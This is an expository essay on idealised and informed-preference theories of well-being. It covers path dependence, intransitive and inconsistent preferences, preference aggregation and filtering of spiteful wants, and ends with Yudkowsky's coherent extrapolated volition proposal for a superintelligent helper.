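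In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch rejects Sobel's defence of idealisation. He had already argued in 2005 that anyone who counts only some actual desires, even without idealising them, must explain why the others do not matter. A critic could similarly grant Sobel that an informed desire is directed more accurately at its object, but ask why accuracy should give a desire more authority if there is no independent worth for it to be accurate about. Sobel can answer that the theory was always about wanting that particular object, and that a desire for something the person has confused with it was never the relevant desire.

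That seems to me a good answer as far as it goes, but it goes less far than most of the definitions do.

It justifies giving people a true picture of their options, but it does not clearly justify calming them down, as Harsanyi and Arneson do, or gradually removing an old grudge, as Brandt does. An angry man may already see his options clearly. It also relies on the accurate forecast that Sobel had earlier argued is so hard to obtain.

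### The order of learning

Another objection is that the same facts can be presented in many ways, with different effects on what people want. The philosopher David Velleman raised it against Brandt's definition in 1988. A surgeon can say that nine patients in ten survive an operation or that one in ten dies. Denny would give up his piano if he vividly imagined the families his money could save. But he could also vividly imagine thirty years of playing Schubert in the evenings, and the instruction to be vivid leaves open how long he should spend on each.

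Learning about one's life is subject to *path dependence*, meaning that the order in which a person learns the facts can change the values they end up with, as with the slaughterhouse and the pig farmers. A natural reply is to present the facts in every way and let the effects balance out, much as Sobel's ice-cream tester changes the order of the flavours. That works for ice cream because a clean palate returns the taster to roughly the same state each time, but learning about one's life has no such reset.

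The condition for avoiding it can be written down. Let V be a person's present values, and let a(V) be the values they would have after experience a. Order makes no difference to two experiences, a and b, if

b(a(V)) = a(b(V))

We can ignore the order of experiences altogether only if, for every pair of experiences a and b and at every stage of the process, having a and then b leaves the person with the same wants as having b and then a. Ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 different orders, so if this condition fails often, there could be a great many informed versions of one person who want different things despite having the same knowledge.

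Someone who believes in independent values can say that the right order is whichever one leads to the truth. A subjectivist cannot, because on their view the values at the end of the process are what make an answer right. If two orders are equally good in other respects but lead to different values, there may be no fact about which values are really the person's own.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the problem with a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill plenty of game and become chief. In other circumstances, the same man might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. He might have wondered whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, would ever go completely dark. It would be absurd to tell the hunter that he *really* wants to study such boards and just doesn't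 know it. The essay concludes that people have no set of values they really want, because circumstances largely determine what they value.

One reader of the essay suggested treating the mathematician as an ideal advisor, who may well recommend more game to the hunter, much as someone can recommend a film they don't want to see again. Another thought that the two men differ less than they appear to. Mathematicians also want status and enjoy puzzles, so hunting and proving theorems may be different means to similar ends. A third observed that a question can still have an answer when that answer depends on many circumstances, though perhaps a more complicated one.

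The first reply works if the mathematician respects the hunter's way of life. If he has come to think that killing animals is wrong, he may advise the hunter to stop, while a version of the hunter who had become a great chief would advise him to continue. The second reply probably reduces the number of real conflicts, but it is hard to believe that a vegetarian's objection to killing is only another route to status. The third reply is right in principle, but applying it requires a rule for how the answer depends on the circumstances, and a subjectivist has to derive that rule from the hunter himself.

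Chance events in ordinary life often shape people's values. In an example from Carlsmith, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is keen on cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. If you had met someone else that week, you might now have different values, and it would be odd to call either set a mistake.

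### Who chooses the procedure?

If different procedures for idealising a person give different answers, something has to determine which one is right. Carlsmith considers three possibilities and finds problems with all of them.

Full information may not be enough to pick out one idealised self as the standard. It has some claim to be special, because someone who has it has nothing further to learn from the world. But if knowing some of the facts cannot tell people what to want for its own sake, knowing the rest may not either. A fully informed Harriet still has a cruel desire and a wish to be rid of it, and she needs some further basis for choosing between them. Adding conditions such as empathy or a calm mood brings in values that the facts do not supply. Carlsmith asks why we should trust what we want when calm more than what we want when emotions run high.

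The person's present standards might instead determine which idealised self to use, as they do in Yudkowsky's account of the word "right". The advantage is that the standards are the person's own. But people are often as divided about how to think as about what to want, and their answers may vary with the weather or what they had for breakfast. This approach also puts those standards beyond criticism. If someone were willing to stare at a pattern that reprogrammes human brains, most of us would want to say that they were making a mistake.

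Judging an idealisation procedure by the standards the person would have if idealised is circular. Carlsmith adds that this test is too easy to pass, because a procedure can change people so that they approve of it. Anyone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could also make you grateful for the change.

A gentler example shows how hard it is to separate insight from manipulation. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. A woman who cares deeply about others learns that it would convert her too. It is unclear whether her ideal self should read it, because she now thinks it would corrupt her, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. One test for manipulation is whether the method would have worked equally well with any message, as hypnosis might. By that test the novel is not manipulative,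 because it works through its content. But the test would count growing up in a town as manipulation, since people become attached to whichever town it is, and few would call that brainwashing.

Most reasonable idealisation procedures may agree, in which case these objections matter little. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and thinks that even partial agreement would be useful. He can be fairly confident that eating bricks would be a mistake for him, because it is unlikely that many of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to it, even if they disagree about a great deal else. An idealised self can be a useful standard without having an exact boundary, just as "bald" is a useful word without one. If every plausible version of a patient wanted the pain to stop, a helper would not need to know which version was the real one.

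When idealised versions of a person disagree, Carlsmith thinks the person has to choose between them, and partly makes themselves who they are by choosing. One of his friends was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could simply refuse to follow that self. What you would become under certain conditions is one more fact about you, and you still have to decide what to do about it.

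He still consults imaginary versions of himself. He sometimes pictures a ghost of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people, but is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. He trusts it partly because it is so limited. When he imagines it copying itself, altering its own mind and building a civilisation of ghosts, he still wishes it well, but becomes less and less sure that he should do as it says.

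A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that deferring to an idealised self is safe only for people whose values are still unsettled. If the idealisation procedures agree, these people gain by following them, and if the procedures disagree, no answer is wrong and they lose nothing. But someone who already has firm convictions, and has checked them for obvious mistakes, could give up something worth fighting for in exchange for the result of an arbitrary procedure. Carlsmith replied that very uncertain people might also choose to be cautious, and that caution about such procedures may be reasonable in general.

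## Wants that cannot all be satisfied

A person's actual wants often conflict, and correcting her beliefs may not reconcile them. Harriet, for example, wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't want this. A person may also want two things that she cannot have together, want something now that she will not want in ten years, or prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A helper who acts for several people faces all these problems, as well as conflicts between people.

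### Trade-offs and circles

A father wants to hear his daughter's concert and his son's, but both start at seven on Friday. Neither want is mistaken. If he cares more about one concert, a helper can get him to that one, but it would be better to persuade one of the schools to change its date. Circumstances cause this kind of conflict, and a powerful helper can sometimes change them so that he doesn't have to give anything up.

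It is harder to help someone who has no settled view of how to trade one thing off against another. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes a choice between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one close to nature. You might choose the first after an annoying journey home, but the second if the estate agent has hung beautiful pictures of nature on the wall, even though you don't think the pictures are a reason to choose it. Indifference doesn't explain this, because if you were indifferent, a slightly larger version of either flat would settle the choice, and it often doesn't.

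People who weigh several things at once can also end up going round in a circle. Thoma gives another three flats:

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone who chooses by counting advantages will prefer D to C, because D is larger and has a shorter commute. She will prefer E to D, because E is larger and closer to nature, and C to E, because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Each comparison is sensible, but together they give her no favourite. Economists call preferences *transitive* if anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Her preferences are intransitive, and Thoma notes that most of the evidence for intransitive preferences comes from choices like this one, between options that differ in several ways.

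Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* discusses how to help an eater who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If he has onions, he should be willing to pay a waiter ten pence to swap them for mushrooms, ten more to swap the mushrooms for pineapple, and ten more to get his onions back. He then has the pizza he started with and is thirty pence poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. It gives him a reason to change one of his three preferences, but no reason to change any particular one.

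Arbital suggests four ways of helping him. One is to give him whatever he would pick with all three toppings in front of him. This assumes that a choice from the full menu counts for more than a choice from a pair, which is plausible here because he would see every option. It is less plausible with thirty toppings, which might confuse him.

The helper could instead find out which topping he would enjoy most, if necessary by measuring his brain activity. Amounts of enjoyment cannot form a cycle, so this always gives an answer, but it assumes that enjoyment is what he wants from a pizza. On Arbital, giving a vegetarian pepperoni just because he would like the taste best counts as unhelpful. Enjoyment can therefore settle the question only among toppings he is willing to eat.

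A more modest helper would let him choose his own topping and just make sure it isn't poisonous, since he certainly prefers pizza without poison. This respects his freedom, but it overlooks how the helper can influence his choice through the order in which it offers the toppings. If he first chooses between onions and pineapple, and then between the winner and mushrooms, he ends up with mushrooms. If he starts with pineapple and mushrooms, he ends up with onions, and if he starts with mushrooms and onions, he ends up with pineapple. A waiter who knew this could get him to choose whichever topping the restaurant needed to use up.

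Finally, the helper could work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular. This is a small idealisation, and it assumes that the answer does not depend on how somebody explains the circularity to him. If it does, Arbital recommends going back to one of the other three methods.

Arbital describes a man whose preferences among three pizza toppings are circular, but who would rather have any of the three than green peppers. Its list of unhelpful responses includes refusing to deal with him because his preferences are incoherent, and giving him green peppers because the helper likes them. Only a small part of what he wants is circular, and a helper can still act on the rest.

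### Is inconsistency a mistake?

Many economists who study irrational behaviour assume that inconsistent choices are errors, and that people have a consistent set of preferences underneath them. *Preference purification* is the attempt to recover those preferences by asking what people would choose if they had complete information, paid full attention, could reason without limit and had perfect self-control.

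Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept this way of thinking in some cases. When several companies sell the same electricity on complicated tariffs, people often fail to choose the cheapest, and nobody doubts that they would rather pay less. A well-known experiment with coffee mugs is a harder case. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were first given the mug and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. Having just been handed a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as much, but this does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

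Infante and colleagues take their main example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue that a cafeteria cannot avoid influencing its customers, because people tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. One customer, Joe, takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. To find out what he "really" prefers, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with the intelligence of Einstein, a supercomputer's memory and the self-control of Gandhi. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. But if nothing in Joe's values determines how much enjoyment makes up for a given loss of health, SuperReasoner cannot work out which to choose, however intelligent he is. He may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of good reasoning that he would break by taking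 it. They conclude that purifiers imagine a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside each person, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one.

Hausman replied that purification does not need an inner chooser. Someone might care about her health and know that sugar is bad for it, but occasionally binge on sugar and always regret it. The rest of her psychology shows that she would choose fruit if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *'On the Econ within'* by giving Joe a more balanced set of concerns. He cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures and being spontaneous. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for it, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which of these moods represents his true self may not help, because his answer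 could depend on where he is when asked.

Both sides seem right about their own example. Regret is good evidence of what a person wants when it always favours the same option, but not when it changes with whatever he happens to be looking at. The disagreement is about how many people are like Joe.

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defines a person's purified preferences as those of a version of the person whose attitudes are consistent and otherwise as close as possible to the real person's. The definition does not assume that anyone already has such preferences. Beck compares this to tidying a room, as opposed to peeling an onion to find what is inside. The definition works well for the woman with the binges, because changing one intention makes her attitudes consistent.

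It works badly for the pizza eater. Reversing any one of his three preferences breaks the circle, so there are three consistent versions of him, all equally close. One likes onions best, one pineapple and one mushrooms. Beck admits that several versions may be equally close, and turns to widely shared beliefs about what is good for people. Those beliefs may favour fruit over cake, but they are unlikely to favour one pizza topping over another, and either way they are not the person's own wants.

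Thoma thinks purifiers commit a fallacy. Even if rational people must have precise and consistent preferences, it does not follow that an imprecise person already has some that an economist could measure. She may have several equally good ways to become consistent, and until she chooses one, there is no fact about which option is better for her. Thoma warns that economists who ignore this tend to rely on their own values instead, for example by supposing that everyone who chooses an unhealthy snack really prefers the healthy one.

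These arguments do not discredit every use of informed preferences. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, points out that a theory of welfare can require accurate information and reasonable consistency without claiming that anyone's preferences are perfectly consistent. A false belief about a train time or a drug is still a mistake, and it can be corrected whether or not Joe has a true preference about cake.

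### Counting only choices that never reverse

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a method that does not rely on hidden preferences. They say a person *unambiguously* chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options are and however they are presented. A helper should respect these choices and accept that her other choices do not determine which option is better for her.

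Suppose someone values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. She always takes the mug over $2 and always takes $10 over the mug. Her choice between the mug and $5 depends on the framing, so the method does not rank them.

The method can never produce a circular ranking. Suppose the pizza eater unambiguously chose onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. With all three on the menu, he could not choose pineapple, because onions are available. He could not choose mushrooms, because pineapple is available, and he could not choose onions, because mushrooms are available. But he does choose something, so at least one of the three choices is not unambiguous.

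If he picks onions from the full menu, his choice of mushrooms over onions reverses and his other two choices stand. A helper who has all three toppings should then serve onions, in line with Arbital's first suggestion. If the kitchen has run out of pineapple, the method does not determine whether he is better off with onions or mushrooms.

Thoma regards these gaps in the ranking as a strength, because they match what is unsettled in the person. Infante and colleagues call the basic criterion "rather unhelpful". It may indeed leave a great deal unranked, because it ignores every choice that ever reverses. Sugden (2005) reports in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* that people who face exactly the same choice twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time.

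Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to set aside some choices, such as those made in confusion, so that the rest conflict less. But somebody has to decide which ones. Suppose a man picks fruit when choosing a day ahead, but picks cake on the day. Some will trust the earlier choice because temptation was far away, and others the later one because only then could he properly appreciate the cake. Bernheim and Rangel say that his choices alone cannot settle this. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on how to handle such cases, and ask theorists to be explicit about the values behind their methods.

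A helper still has to act even when there is no right answer about which option is better. Sugden describes passing a cabinet of cold, sweet drinks in a shop on a hot day. He is thirsty but dislikes sweetness, hesitates, and buys one. He would not have bought it if the cans had been on a lower shelf. He knows that this preference is arbitrary, but he still values being able to satisfy it. If many people feel as he does, the helper can do them some good by leaving them free to choose, even when no choice is the right one.

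### Wanting not to have a want

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt made wants about wants, which he called *second-order* desires, central to his account of what a person is. He described one addict who craves a drug but wants not to crave it, and another who craves it just as strongly and is glad to crave it. They have the same first-order desires, but only the unwilling addict would thank a helper who got rid of the craving.

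People who are happy with themselves can have second-order wants too. Voorhoeve compares two lovers of fine food who enjoy the same dishes, only one of whom would gladly exchange this taste for a love of music. A helper who takes them both to dinner will please them equally, but only that one would like a year of piano lessons. Voorhoeve argues that people without second-order wants would be incapable of much that matters in life. Loving someone partly means wanting to go on loving them, and a person who ranked possible wants only by how easy they were to satisfy would have no lasting commitment to anyone or anything.

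The second-order want should not always win. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery but is ashamed of it, because he has learned to think of it as stealing. He wishes he were the kind of boy who would turn Jim in. His first-order want to help Jim is much the better one. A second-order want can rest on a false belief, other people's disapproval or a bad mood, so the helper has to examine it like any other want. Harriet's wish probably has authority because she holds it steadily and nothing else she cares about supports her spite.

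### Wants that change over time

Parfit asked in 1984 whether a person's past wants still count. Suppose that what a man wanted most when he was young was to be a poet, and that he wanted this whether or not he would go on wanting it. Now he is older and has no interest in poetry. Few people will think he has any reason to start writing poems for the sake of his younger self. Many ordinary wants, however, are conditional on their lasting. Someone who wants a swim this afternoon usually wants it only if she will still feel like swimming then, so a helper who cancels the trip when she changes her mind doesn't frustrate any want of hers.

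Another of Parfit's cases makes past wants harder to dismiss. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. She must either break her promise to the young man or refuse what her husband now wants. Unlike the would-be poet, the nobleman foresaw that his wants might change and asked for help against it.

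The philosopher Krister Bykvist has discussed choices that themselves change what a person wants. You are wondering whether to marry. You know that if you marry you will wish you were single, and if you stay single you will wish you were married. Bykvist argues that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it does not matter. Suppose that you would rate the two lives like this:

| | Marriage | Single life |
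|---|---|---|
| Your ratings if you marry | 4 | 7 |
| Your ratings if you stay single | 9 | 3 |

Only the 4 and the 3 are ratings of a life by someone living it. Bykvist's view therefore implies that you should marry, though you will envy single people, and that the single person's favourable view of marriage is irrelevant.

This approach is attractive because the choice otherwise seems to guarantee regret. But it requires both versions of you to use the same scale, which is no easier to check than it was for the women of 25 and 60. It also ignores what you want now. Voorhoeve discusses Paul, an artist who might become a banker, and objects that counting only the banker's rating neglects Paul's present interest in shaping his own future wants. But counting only his present wants has the same weakness as Sidgwick's definition, since Paul the banker would no longer share them. Voorhoeve finds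 serious faults in both measures and suggests using a list of goods that people with many different outlooks recognise as valuable. The list would avoid the problem, but it would no longer measure how well Paul's life goes by what Paul wants.

### Disagreements that facts can settle

When two people want different things, the helper can ask whether they would still disagree if both knew the facts. Two parents may quarrel about which medicine to give their child because each believes the other's choice will do harm. Both want the child to get well, so a good drug trial could end the quarrel. A compromise would be a poor solution, since half a dose of each medicine may be worse than a full dose of either. Arbital gives the similar example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would be happy to settle on a figure between their two estimates, but they can agree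 on how to find the true value.

Correct information can also create conflicts. Two neighbours who share a field they think is worthless may live in peace until they learn that there is oil under it. Correct information can also reveal that people agreed only because some of them were mistaken. Suppose two men want to fight a duel because each is 90% sure of winning. A helper who gave people whatever they all wanted would help them fight. But the men cannot both be right about their chances, and if they knew the true odds, at least one of them might prefer not to fight.

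Other conflicts would remain however much people knew. Two people may know everything about juice and still want different kinds. If you can carry only one kind, Arbital advises bringing one that they both like. If there is none, it advises looking for one that the first person likes and the second can tolerate, or the reverse, and tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. People may also want different things for their town or country because they value different things, and learning more may not change what any of them wants.

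### Three voters and no winner

Three fully informed people are deciding what to do with a plot of land. Ana would like allotments (A) most, then a bandstand (B), then a car park (C). Ben ranks the options BCA and Cleo ranks them CAB. They put each pair to a vote:

- A beats B, because Ana and Cleo prefer it.
- B beats C, because Ana and Ben prefer it.
- C beats A, because Ben and Cleo prefer it.

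Each of the three has consistent preferences, but a majority prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this in the eighteenth century. Thoma's flats follow the same pattern. Size, commute and closeness to nature each rank the flats differently, and counting advantages amounts to a majority vote among the three criteria. The order of the votes matters here too, because whoever sets the agenda can make any of the three options win.

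The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, compares any two options only by how people rank those two, and does not let one person dictate the result. So a helper who wants a consistent answer has to give up one of these conditions or find out more than how people rank the options.

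### Adding up preferences

An obvious thing to find out is how *much* people want things. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo each rate the options from 0 to 10:

| | Allotments | Bandstand | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Cleo | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 11 |

The circle has gone, and the bandstand wins. Harsanyi gave a famous argument for adding in this way. His aggregation theorem of 1955 has three assumptions:

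1. Each person's preferences among gambles fit the standard theory of expected utility, so that numbers U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ represent them.
2. The preferences that we use to judge for the whole group fit the same theory, with numbers W.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group's judgement is indifferent between them too.

It follows that, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking,

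W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where each w is a fixed weight. If the group's judgement also favours any change that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive. Roughly, the proof goes as follows. By the third assumption, the value of an outcome for the group depends only on its values for the individuals. By the other two, a fifty-fifty gamble is worth exactly halfway between its two outcomes, both for each person and for the group. A group value that always keeps to the halfway point in this way has to be a weighted sum.

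This result is remarkable because none of the assumptions involves adding people's preferences together. But it can conflict with ordinary ideas of fairness, as the economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967. Suppose giving the first person the juice they like is as good for the group as giving the second person theirs. Then a weighted sum makes tossing a coin no better than simply choosing the first person, whereas most people, like Arbital, would toss the coin.

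The theorem also does not determine the weights. Cleo lives beside the plot, and perhaps she cares twice as much about it as the others do. If we double her numbers, the allotments get 26, the bandstand 19 and the car park 21, so the allotments win. We can't tell from her preferences among gambles whether to double them, because the doubled numbers represent those preferences equally well. Scaling everyone's numbers from 0 to 10 is a convention, and a bad one if one person's 0 is a mild disappointment and another's is losing her home.

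Greaves and Lederman insist that some comparisons between people are obviously true. For example, when someone gives $5 for a mosquito net, the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain far more than the giver loses. A hedonist could try to explain this by comparing the two people's experiences. But someone who thinks well-being consists in satisfied preferences has only a separate preference ranking for each person, and nothing to connect the rankings.

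Harsanyi tried to compare different people's preferences by using what philosophers call *extended preferences*. If Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish, we can ask somebody whether they would rather be Makena, with her tastes, eating meat, or Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. The answer puts both lives on a single scale. Greaves and Lederman think such questions make sense, since we can easily say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. But they reject Harsanyi's view that everyone would give the same answers if fully informed. They also argue that any version of the approach must override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many lives impossible to compare, or accept some very strange claims about how preferences make things better.

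Helpers routinely compare the strength of different wants by looking at what people will give up, how upset they are and what they need to live. These comparisons are rough but good enough for the mosquito net. They are much less reliable for the bandstand, where the result depends on whether Cleo's feelings count one and a half times as much as Ana's or the same.

### Wants directed at other people

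So far every want has gone into the sum, including the pleasure that somebody might take in another person's pain. Weighing wants by their strength does not always keep such wants in check. In a note of 2023 on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with a disturbing example. Suppose that people bargain over the future, and that if the talks fail, a lottery makes one of them dictator. One person in a hundred sincerely wants to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the rest, the lottery is then worth about

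0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is slightly worse than getting nothing at all. They would therefore do better to give the spiteful 1% everything, in return for not being tortured. Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from such a lottery. A different starting point would remove this particular threat, but a spiteful want would still count for something.

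Harsanyi left sadistic, envious, resentful and malicious preferences out of the utilitarian sum. He argued that utilitarians care about people's wants out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person cannot require helping him to hurt another. On his view, a sadist remains a member of the moral community, with only the hostile part of his personality excluded. This answer is humane, but it is in tension with Harsanyi's own principle that only a person's wants determine what is good for that person. It also changes what his aggregation theorem means, because the numbers in the sum no longer represent what people actually prefer.

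In the 1970s, Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from *external* preferences, about what other people should have. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Say 40 people want to swim and 50 want to see plays, but another 20, who never swim, favour the pool because they admire athletes. If everyone's preference counts, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin objects that this counts the swimmers twice, once for their own wants and again because other people are on their side. It is worse if the 20 vote against the theatre because they despise the people who go there.

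Intrusive wants can cause trouble even without malice. The economist Amartya Sen imagined two men, one of them a prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, and would next like to read it himself. If each man may decide for himself whether to read, then the other man reading it is better than nobody reading it, because he wants to, and nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it, because the prude doesn't want to. But both men would rather the prude read it than the other man, so the ranking again forms a circle. If we count only what each man wants for himself, the circle disappears, and the man who wants to read the book gets it.

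Applied strictly, Dworkin's rule would also exclude many admirable wants, such as Desdemona's wish to have the cake split evenly because that is fair, or parents' wish for their children to do well. Harsanyi's narrower rule excludes only hostile wants, but somebody then has to judge which wants are hostile. A man who wants his neighbour's loud parties to stop may want to sleep, or he may dislike seeing his neighbour happy, or both.

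In a 1986 work on "laundering" preferences, Robert Goodin looked to people themselves for reasons to filter their wants. Someone like Harriet would prefer that nobody act on her spite, so ignoring it respects what she wants. People who have to defend their wants in public may also drop the ones they are ashamed of. These reasons will not work for a contented sadist, who has no wish to be rid of his cruelty and may be happy to defend it.

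The alternative is to count every want but forbid certain outcomes, for instance by giving people rights that no majority can override. That would protect the sadist's victim from torture, but his spite would still influence every decision that the rights leave open, such as whether she has to work on her birthday. A helper who cares about both of them seems to have no reason to give his spite any weight.

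## Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 example of Fred and the boxes comes from a proposal for a machine that would act for everyone alive. He expected people to build a superintelligence one day, a machine far better than any human at achieving its goals and powerful enough to remake the world, and he asked what it should aim at. His answer was humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. By "volition" he meant the sense in which Fred wants box B even while asking for box A. The machine would extrapolate everyone's volition and act on the wishes that then agreed.

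Yudkowsky uses "coherent" to mean that the machine should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and elsewhere keep several acceptable futures open. He does not claim that the wishes must always agree. In an example on Arbital, nearly everyone would still object to being turned into paperclips after any amount of reflection, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The machine should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

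### Four ways of improving a wish

Yudkowsky describes CEV, in what he calls poetic terms, as what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and "had grown up farther together".

*Knew more* covers Fred's mistake about the diamond, but more knowledge does not always give a clear answer. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that he might have the wrong box, or to discuss what should happen if he does, yet would be indignant to find it empty. He wants the helper to obey him, but he also wants the diamond, which he won't get if the helper obeys.

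*Thought faster* applies to people who have the facts but have not finished thinking. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also includes thinking more cleverly, as if with more neurons. This change could take someone much further from who they are now.

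The third condition, *were more the people we wished we were*, is meant for someone like Fred when he decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The machine can do what no human can and look inside Fred's mind, where it finds that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest to justify himself. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. There are no such beings, but the machine predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will keep growing even after he learns this. If it models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred gives up the plan and is horrified that he ever had it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, so doing it for him would not be helping him. (He would refuse to do it anyway, on Steve's account.)

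This is a good answer for Fred, because he already disapproves of his hatred. If he were proud of it and wished he had fewer scruples, the same condition might make him more dangerous, because it makes people more like what they admire, even if that is bad.

Yudkowsky includes the phrase *had grown up farther together* because people change one another, and a model of each person alone would leave this out. He hopes that a model in which people live and argue together will include the influences that make them kinder. But people can also make one another worse, so the machine needs some basis for choosing which influences to model. He suggests, for example, that it need not search for the most appealing trash-talk television to include.

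The definition also applies to itself. Before working out what Fred wants, the machine works out which of his desires he would want it to count. It may then change its own method of extrapolation if people would want it to.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduces three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish, which he calls ad hoc and expected to replace.

*Spread* is uncertainty about what a person would want. For example, the machine may be able to predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. If you have not yet decided what kind of person to be, that uncertainty may affect millions of later choices. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, which can exist even when the machine predicts your wishes accurately. For example, you might not want the banana once you had it, but complain indignantly if you didn't get it.

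*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At a short distance, you would readily agree with the wish once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, you would need a long education and much argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

Fred's wish for box B is a short distance away, and his wish to spare Steve is a medium distance away. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, we would consider both distances short. Fred's regret over Steve would then seem as easy to understand as his regret over the box.

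It is often easier to tell what people would object to than what they would choose. In another of his examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the machine has to work out how he would design one. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, and slightly different teaching would produce different designs. But even without that teaching, he would certainly not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips, though he doesn't know what either of those is.

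### How much agreement is enough?

The rules Yudkowsky first proposed for acting on extrapolated wishes reflect this difference. A shared wish counts for more when more people have it, when they feel strongly or have a settled view, and when there is little spread or muddle. So a firm, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but one could multiply the percentage of people who hold a wish by a score for its strength and clarity. If the minority's wish scores 0.9 and the majority's scores 0.1, the totals are 9 for the minority and 6 for the majority.

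Under Yudkowsky's proposal, preventing something requires less agreement among people's extrapolated wishes than bringing it about. As the extrapolated selves grow more distant from present people, their approval also loses weight faster than their objections. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky does not think the machine should therefore fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This is sensible when a refusal keeps options open, as it does here, but less so when a refusal harms people. If those remote selves objected to curing a disease, for reasons just as obscure, people would die if the machine obeyed them.

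Within two days, Yudkowsky had withdrawn these rules from the starting design. He decided that he had confused a good set of arrangements to live under with a good procedure for finding out what arrangements people want. Requiring broad agreement may suit the arrangements, but it makes the procedure hard to change. If people need near-unanimity to change the rules, they are stuck with whatever the programmers happened to write. A rule that requires compromise is especially hard to remove, because people have to compromise over removing it. He therefore wanted people to be able to rewrite the whole procedure if their view won strongly enough. He left the old rules in the essay and said they might return if they did not cause this problem.

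The change makes the design easier to correct but gives minorities less protection. A firmly opposed 10% who could have blocked an ordinary measure might not be able to block a new set of rules.

### A starting point that can replace itself

CEV is only an *initial dynamic*, or starting procedure. The machine's first task is to work out what humanity would want such a machine to be. The answer could be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, a legislature or no machine at all, in which case the machine shuts down. The programmers only need to write a procedure good enough to find a better one.

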